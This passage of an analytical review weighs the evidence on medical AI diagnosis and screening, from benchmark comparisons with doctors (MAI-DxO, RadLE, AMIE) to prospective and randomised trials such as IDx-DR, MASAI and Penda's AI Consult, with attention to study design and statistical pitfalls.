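The 47-point gap is far too large to be luck, so the main concern is whether the doctors had a fair chance. The 2025 study recruited 21 doctors from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, because the original cases are online, and asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case. A doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague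 or refer the patient to a specialist. In the *Science* study, access to textbooks and online references raised doctors' accuracy from 22% to 36%, according to EconoTimes. Advice from specialists might have raised it further.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a hospital team. The answer depends on the model's intended use. A lone generalist is a fair comparison for a model used in a remote clinic where the doctor has nobody to consult, but not for one used in a teaching hospital.

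The evidence for the grading is stronger. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors, and disagreed with the judge on only five. In four of those, the judge had been too strict. This is reassuring because the judge, OpenAI's o3, also powered the version of MAI-DxO they checked and could have favored its own diagnoses. A panel of physicians also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

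Memorisation is another possible explanation, but the 2025 system did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the 248 older ones. Most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended. Checking a newer model in the same way requires newer cases.

### What the emergency cases add and what simulation leaves out

None of the NEJM patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that always suspected a serious disease could therefore do well on these cases, and Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose such a disease in a healthy person. They also did not know whether their results applied to common conditions.

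The *Science* study added 325 patients from a major database of emergency room admissions, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and the doctors 47%. The system did slightly worse than on the NEJM cases and the doctors clearly better, so the gap narrowed from 47 points to 33. The gap is still large, so the system's advantage does not depend on rare, puzzling cases. However, the doctors came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better on the kind of patients they see every day.

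Both sets leave out much of a doctor's work. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that multiple-choice tests are unrealistic because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." SDBench removes the summary, but its gatekeeper answers every clear question at once and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may be confused, frightened or mistaken. Participants cannot see how ill the patient looks. Ordering another test adds to the bill but causes no delay, pain or complications.

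The text interface may also put doctors at a disadvantage. A gatekeeper that refuses vague requests will probably refuse more from doctors used to shorthand than from a model that writes out full test names. Researchers could check this by reporting the number of refusals for each.

### Other comparisons with a model working alone

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of doctors with AI. The model worked alone in five of them, those led by Tu (2025) and by Saab, Liévin, Brodeur and Ferber (all 2026).

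| Study | Task | Measure | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Text consultations with patient actors, 159 scenarios | Correct diagnosis listed first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues | Similar consultations, with skin photographs, heart traces and documents | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Treatment over several visits with patient actors, 100 scenarios | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
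| Brodeur and colleagues | Second opinions on 76 real emergency patients at triage | Exact or nearly exact diagnosis | 55% | 67% |
| Ferber and colleagues | Simulated emergency department, 311 past cases | Correct diagnosis | 78% | 88% |

The models outperformed the doctors in every comparison, but the doctors' scores varied greatly. Doctors diagnosed 47% of Microsoft's emergency cases correctly and 78% of Ferber's, which covered only eight diagnoses. "More accurate than doctors" therefore means little without a description of the cases, the doctors and the grading. In the first three studies in the table, the doctors also had to consult by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them.

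Brodeur and colleagues came closest to ordinary conditions because they used the records of patients already treated at a Boston hospital. They compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced hospital doctors at three points between triage and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At triage, o1 gave the right answer for nine more of the 76 patients than the better doctor did, a difference of 12 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 15 points if the two scores came from separate groups of 76 patients. Using the same patients probably narrows it, but two doctors are too few to support a conclusion about doctors in general. Epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends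 treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively.

### Radiology images: RadLE and ReXVQA

General-purpose models have done much worse on difficult medical images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 hard cases. Two radiologists chose the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions, keeping only those with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could make from the image. Graders who did not know the source of an answer gave one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The table includes the two best models.

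| Group | All 50 cases | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% |

In November 2025, the laboratory that created RadLE reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 51% and overtaken the trainees. That conclusion depends on the trainees' overall score of 45%, which cannot be right because they scored between 53% and 58% on each of the three types of scan. Weighting those results by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation gives 87% for the radiologists instead of 83%, but it reproduces both models' totals. If the trainees scored 56%, Gemini 3 Pro was still behind them.

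The radiologists' lead over the 2025 models is convincing, though its size partly reflects the choice of cases. Including only diagnoses that two radiologists considered unambiguous favours other radiologists, because it leaves out images on which they would disagree. The set also cannot show how often anyone would see disease in a normal scan. The models had to give one diagnosis without expressing uncertainty, so RadLE cannot show whether they would have warned a user that they were unsure. The analysis averaged the four radiologists' scores before comparing them with the models', so it does not account for how much other radiologists might differ.

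The chest X-ray benchmark *ReXVQA* (2025) produced the opposite result. Pal, Lee and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to three radiology residents and to MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. MedGemma got 84% right and the best resident 77%, a difference of about 13 questions. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and residents do not represent qualified radiologists. The questions and answers came from written radiology reports, so a resident who noticed something the report had missed could lose a point. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model also outscored the human readers, so a higher score on this test is weak evidence that a model reads X-rays better than they do.

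### Doctors with and without a model

Unlike the studies described so far, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) included doctors using the model. The researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients, using either their usual references alone or those references and GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group they were in. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone.

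GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is still important. The model alone scored 18 points higher than doctors with their usual references, yet access to it raised the doctors' score by only two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but not one close to 18 points.

Two later studies had different results. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on decisions about patient care, such as treatment and further tests. McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked 20 doctors to list up to ten possible diagnoses for NEJM cases, using search tools either alone or with a Google model. The scores below come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, and the last column shows how much of the gap between doctors and the model closed when doctors could use it.

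| Study | Doctors | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The model with the largest lead over doctors helped them least. The task may partly explain this. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis has to give it up to benefit from a different one, whereas a doctor planning care can add a useful test or precaution from the model's answer. Each of Goh's trials used only five or six cases, so the choice of cases could also explain some of the difference.

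### Members of the public using a model

The gap was much wider when the users had no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever method they would normally use, such as a search engine. Doctors had decided the correct answers.

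| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. The conversations showed two main problems. Participants often left out important details, whereas the models working alone had received the full scenario. Many participants also saw the right answer and did not choose it, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

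Bean and colleagues also used language models to simulate the participants. These simulated users did better than real ones, and their results did not predict where people would fail. The same could be true of other tests, such as SDBench, that use a language model in place of a patient.

The participants were imagining an illness, whereas a real patient would have more reason to read the answer carefully and could answer follow-up questions that the written scenario did not cover. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. People might therefore not do as badly with current models, but a high score for a current model working alone would not be enough to show that they would do well.

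### Why the model's score does not predict the pair's score

Suppose a person and a model first answer the same cases separately. Let *D* be the share the person gets right alone, *G* the share only the model gets right, and *L* the share only the person gets right. The model's own score is:

model alone = *D* + *G* − *L*

The person then sees the model's answers. If *a* is the share of the *G* cases in which the person accepts the model's correct answer, and *b* is the share of the *L* cases in which the model's wrong answer misleads them, then:

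person with model = *D* + *aG* − *bL*

This leaves out the rare cases in which two wrong answers lead the person to a right one. A benchmark measures only the model's own score, not *a* or *b*, which depend on the user, how the model presents its answers and the time available.

Suppose a doctor gets 74 of 100 cases right. A model gets 92 right, including 20 that the doctor missed, but misses two that the doctor got right. If the doctor sees the model's answers, accepts three of the 20 useful corrections, and is misled in one of the two cases that only the model missed, the doctor will get 76 right. Copying every answer from the model would give 92, and always picking the correct answer when the two disagree would give 94.

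A doctor who catches both of this model's errors can reject only one of its 20 useful corrections and still outperform it. Rejecting two brings the pair back to 92. Better models make fewer errors for a doctor to catch, so even occasional wrong rejections can make the pair less accurate than the model alone.

The model may also do worse with lay users than it did alone, because it has only the information they type. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study lost accuracy by giving the model incomplete information and then by disregarding correct suggestions.

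### Whether models would do better without a human in the loop

Some people argue from these results that the human is the problem and that current models should work alone. The three studies that tested all three conditions partly support this, because the model alone scored highest in each. Models have also improved since those studies. In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors.

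A model that works alone on a written case still benefits from the work of whoever examined the patient and selected the facts. Tu and colleagues tested a model that had to gather this information itself, and it did better than doctors. However, the patients were actors with a prepared story, and Google had trained the model specifically for medical conversations. Ordinary products may do less well even with written cases. In a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health failed to recommend emergency care in 52% of the cases that required it. The missed cases included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

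Ferber and colleagues' system had to find information in simulated hospital records and decide what to do next. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. This is evidence that the system was better than these doctors at the task, but it still failed to request almost half of the relevant procedures.

For the NOHARM benchmark, researchers rated how harmful the advice of 31 models could be on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' scores on other medical and AI tests were only moderately related to their safety. A doctor who reviews a model's advice and rejects some that is good may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are dangerous.

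The best test would compare doctors alone, doctors with the model, and the model alone on the same kinds of patients. If the model would have to gather its own information in practice, it should have to do so in the test. Researchers should also report how often the doctors corrected the model's errors, how often they rejected its correct answers, and how serious the consequences would have been. Microsoft's planned hospital study will have patients talk directly to MAI-DxO and compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones, but it will not test whether doctors do better work with the system.

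## Trials in live clinical practice

In a working clinic, unlike in a study of recorded cases, staff have to gather the facts and obtain a readable image while other patients wait. A device may receive incomplete notes or a blurred photograph, its answer may come too late to use, and the clinician may ignore the answer or trust it too much. A study in live practice can measure how often these problems occur and whether they affect patients.

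### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

An early example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's system could return a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

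Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject poor images rather than give an unreliable result. But patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

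A sensitivity figure that covers only readable images leaves out patients whose images the system rejects. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the system rejects the images of 20, and its sensitivity on the rest is 90%. It then finds 72 of the 100 and misses eight, and what happens to the other 20 depends on the clinic's rules for rejected images. Google changed those rules during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral got one.

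The system remained accurate in clinical use. In a later prospective study at nine Thai sites, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and specificity was about the same. The problems were with the photographs, the connections and the referral rules, none of which a test on stored images would have included. Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. In a comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, and some showed the patient's eyelid or the curtains.

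### Shadow deployment

A hospital can look for such problems before any patient depends on the device. In a shadow deployment, the device runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions cannot see its output. This shows how much of the incoming data it can use, how quickly it responds and how many alarms it would raise.

Shadow deployment can also serve as the control arm of a trial. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used it this way to test AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians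 and ran it silently for the rest, so that it could count the visits in both groups that ended with a red alert unresolved.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were good, so its clinicians were often ignoring sound advice. Some were writing up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Others got the advice late, because the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda rewrote the software so that it answered in under three seconds on average, coached the clinicians, and showed them how they each compared with their colleagues. The share of unresolved red alerts then fell substantially.

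Without the shadow group, Penda could not have known how many of the problems clinicians would have fixed anyway. But hidden output cannot change anyone's care, so a shadow deployment on its own cannot show whether a device helps. It is also open to verification bias, because a patient may never have a biopsy if only the system flags a possible tumour. The team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output indicates an emergency that the doctor has missed.

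### IDx-DR and thresholds fixed in advance

In a single-arm prospective study, every participant uses the device, with no comparison group. The pivotal trial of IDx-DR, the autonomous device for diabetic retinopathy, is the early model of a rigorous one. A pivotal trial is the main study on which a regulator bases its decision. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training.

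For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them. The maker locked the software before the trial started. An outside company then blocked the maker's access to the system and its results, and neither the clinic staff nor the graders knew the device's results.

The team had discussed the criteria for success with the FDA in advance. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and its targets were 85% and 82.5%. The device achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both intervals lie well above the minimums, so the trial is strong evidence that the device exceeds them. It is weaker evidence that the device exceeds the sensitivity target, because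 the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%.

The protocol also included rules for handling a shortage of diseased patients and unusable images, either of which could have distorted the result. Because too few participants had the disease, the team began partway through to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of these, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other participants, and the analysis corrected the specificity for this enrichment. Operators could make three attempts to get usable images, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make three more. The device still could not give a result for 33 of 852 people, ten of whom had the disease. The main sensitivity figure excludes these ten. If a clinic refers patients without a result to a specialist, the device's failure does not cause it to miss their disease, but if it sends them home, the device's effective sensitivity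 is about 83%.

An almost identical version of the device had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less skilled photography, a less selected group of patients and a better reference standard, which could reveal disease that the device's own pictures did not show. The last explanation suggests that the laboratory figure was too high.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly on the strength of these results. Makers still follow the same approach. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a rival system with more than 1,200 patients. A study of this kind cannot establish whether patients who test positive go on to get treatment, or keep more of their sight than they would have without the device.

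### The MASAI trial

Answering that kind of question requires a comparison group. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the device, so the groups should be alike in every other respect and any later difference comes from either the device or luck. The largest such trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's public programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

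In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI compared two ways of organising screening rather than software with radiologists.

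The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have been quicker, but a higher count does not always mean that patients benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and finding them only leads to needless treatment. Interval cancers are those that radiologists missed or that grew quickly after a clear result. They tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. They are also diagnosed regardless of the software's score, which protects the comparison from verification bias.

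| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. This allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening met the margin narrowly. AusDoc's headline reports a 12% cut in interval cancers, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against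 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that radiologists did 44% less reading. This is about what one would expect if a tenth of the mammograms scored 10, since 100 women would then need 110 readings instead of 200.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but roughly two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and its interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, its sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The value of the extra detections depends on how many of those tumours would have become dangerous. The position paper's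 view is optimistic because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would help show this, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, because doing so would have taken far longer and required many more women. It tested version 1.7.0 of one program (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so it offers no direct evidence about other software. Its control group had two readers for every mammogram, so its result does not apply directly to countries that use only one.

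### Other designs in breast screening

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* was several times larger than MASAI but was not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and the radiologists chose whether to use the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, an increase of about 18%. Radiologists may have used the software more for certain kinds of mammogram, or on less hurried days. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, so the German result is weaker evidence than the Swedish one that the software itself increases detection. But it comes from ordinary work at many sites, which makes it less likely that the gain depends on something peculiar to the Swedish programme.

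A third design applies every method to the same women. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a preset limit, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the first two had found it suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this combination outperformed the usual two readers. Because each woman serves as her own comparison, such a study needs fewer participants than a randomised trial. But once a woman has been recalled because of the software, nobody can learn whether she would have had an interval cancer without it.

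### AMIE: a language model that interviews patients

Google's AMIE, a language-model system that takes a patient's history by text chat, had done well in consultations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients, who used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm. The patient's own doctor then received a transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

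The supervisors stopped none of the chats but intervened with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean many stops in a busy clinic. The patients were also a favourable group, because they had a single complaint, spoke English, used a computer and did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

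Eight weeks later, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list included it for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

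This comparison is not fully independent, because many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient and may have taken some of their ideas from it. For 52 patients the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE may have influenced the reference standard as well. However, in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to look at the output. The research computers also became so slow that after 50 chats the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results average over two systems. The unread summaries and slow replies are among the most useful findings, because a feasibility study is meant to show whether a larger trial is workable and safe enough to attempt.

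### AI Consult: better notes, no clear benefit to patients

Penda's AI Consult has had the most thorough testing of any language model in patient care. In the first study, which covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

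Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made the patients' health the main endpoint. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and an internship, and followed their patients for 14 days. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who has learned from the tool's advice cannot forget it for the next patient. This has a statistical price, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

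1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. If ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be 1.9, and the 9,347 patients in the analysis would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. The raw percentages therefore mix the tool's effect with differences between clinics, which the adjustment is meant to remove. Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison shows a clear effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more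 per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The trial found an improvement at the third and fourth of Fryback and Thornbury's levels but did not demonstrate one at the fifth. One reason may be that most of these patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement in 14 days. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with leading her to an infant's heart defect. Such a finding can barely change a two-week average even when it matters enormously to the family.

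Another reason may be that officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. In 716 cases, the experts judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions concerned good advice, since only 82 alerts were not rated mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

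Clinicians can also trust a tool too much. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over a person, in many fields, including healthcare. In Nairobi, clinicians evidently neglected good advice more often than they over-trusted the tool, but a different tool or a more hurried clinic could reverse that. Long-term use may also weaken clinicians' own skills, which a 14-day follow-up could not detect.

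Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to the tool. But there were only 33 such events across both groups, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

MASAI enrolled its first participant in 2021 and reported its final result in 2026, when the software version it tested was several years old. Language models change even faster. By the time Korom and colleagues published their study of AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, OpenAI had already released more capable models. A hospital might reasonably ask why it should wait for a trial if the product tested will be out of date by the time the results appear.

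The dates show where the time goes.

| Study | Enrolment | Follow-up of each patient | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | January to July 2017 | None | August 2018 |
| MASAI | April 2021 to December 2022 | About two years | January 2026 |
| AMIE | April to November 2025 | Eight weeks | March 2026 |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | April to July 2025 | 14 days | Summer 2026 |

The AI Consult trial enrolled almost 10,000 patients in less than three months. Most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis, writing and peer review, which a team could shorten without weakening the evidence. The first AI Consult study also didn't delay the tool's introduction. Penda had decided to give the tool to half of its clinicians anyway, and choosing them at random made the rollout an experiment.

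Short-term endpoints are the most direct answer to the objection, because errors, waiting times and treatment failures appear within days or weeks. But improving them may not improve the outcome that matters, as the Kenyan results suggest.

Staged reporting lets a long trial produce useful results before it ends. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the three analyses that MASAI published. The first covered 80,033 women and checked that detection had not fallen below a safety limit of three cancers per 1,000. It found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, so the trial could safely continue. The second reported detection and workload for all the women, and the third reported interval cancers. Similarly, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports the cancers found by extra MRI scans well before its main endpoint, which needs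 27 months of follow-up. The protocol has to fix the order of these reports from the start, as it does the endpoints.

Bridging studies aim to show that a new version of a system behaves enough like the old one for the earlier evidence to still apply. When the maker of IDx-DR adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, it ran a new preregistered study at eight primary care practices, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Enrolment took about nine months in 2023. A smaller change might need less testing. For example, a maker could run a new version of a mammography program on the stored images from MASAI, where it is known which women later had cancer. It could then check that the new version sends at least as many of those women's images to two radiologists as the old one did, without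 sending more images overall. A maker can also commit to such tests beforehand in a predetermined change control plan.

Bridging is harder for a language model that advises people. A new version may be more accurate but also wordier, or quicker to raise an alarm. In Penda's first tests, AI Consult gave so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the threshold, fearing that clinicians would stop reading the alerts. Comparing the two versions' answers on stored cases would not show how clinicians respond to the change. A better bridging study would start with a shadow deployment to count the alerts, then randomise clinicians between the old and new versions for a few weeks and record how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice.

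These replies do not remove the delay for outcomes that take years to appear, such as deaths from cancer, so evidence on those outcomes will always concern an older version of the program. That evidence can still be useful, because much of what MASAI tested was a way of working, in which a score determines whether a mammogram gets one reader or two. If a newer program sorts mammograms at least as well and radiologists use it in the same way, the Swedish result remains a reasonable guide. The argument is much weaker when a model's successor does a different job, such as advising patients directly instead of checking a clinician's notes.

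## Studies of systems already in use

A trial ends after months or years, but a hospital may use a device for decades while its staff, equipment and software change. Observational studies draw on records of this routine use, and their findings sometimes contradict the results of the tests that brought a device into use. The best-documented case is a program for reading mammograms.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

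In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, it was meant to mark suspicious areas after the radiologist's initial reading. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers for every 80 they found at screening, about half of those 20 through simple oversight. The maker's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms found that the program raised detection from about 80 to almost 88 in every 100 cancers.

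Few clinics used CAD until insurers paid more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms involved CAD in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 74% of screening mammograms among its patients involved CAD. By 2015 CAD cost the US more than $400 million a year.

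Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied CAD in ordinary clinics, using registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. Their data covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics introduced CAD during that time, so the team could compare results from before and after its introduction at the same clinics. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises their main finding as a loss of overall accuracy.

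| Seven clinics that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, since only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, but the fall in specificity could not. Together, the two changes are about what we would expect if radiologists had only become more willing to recall women. If suspicion scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, as assumed earlier, the same radiologists could have reached 84% sensitivity without CAD by lowering their threshold for recall until specificity fell to 87.2%.

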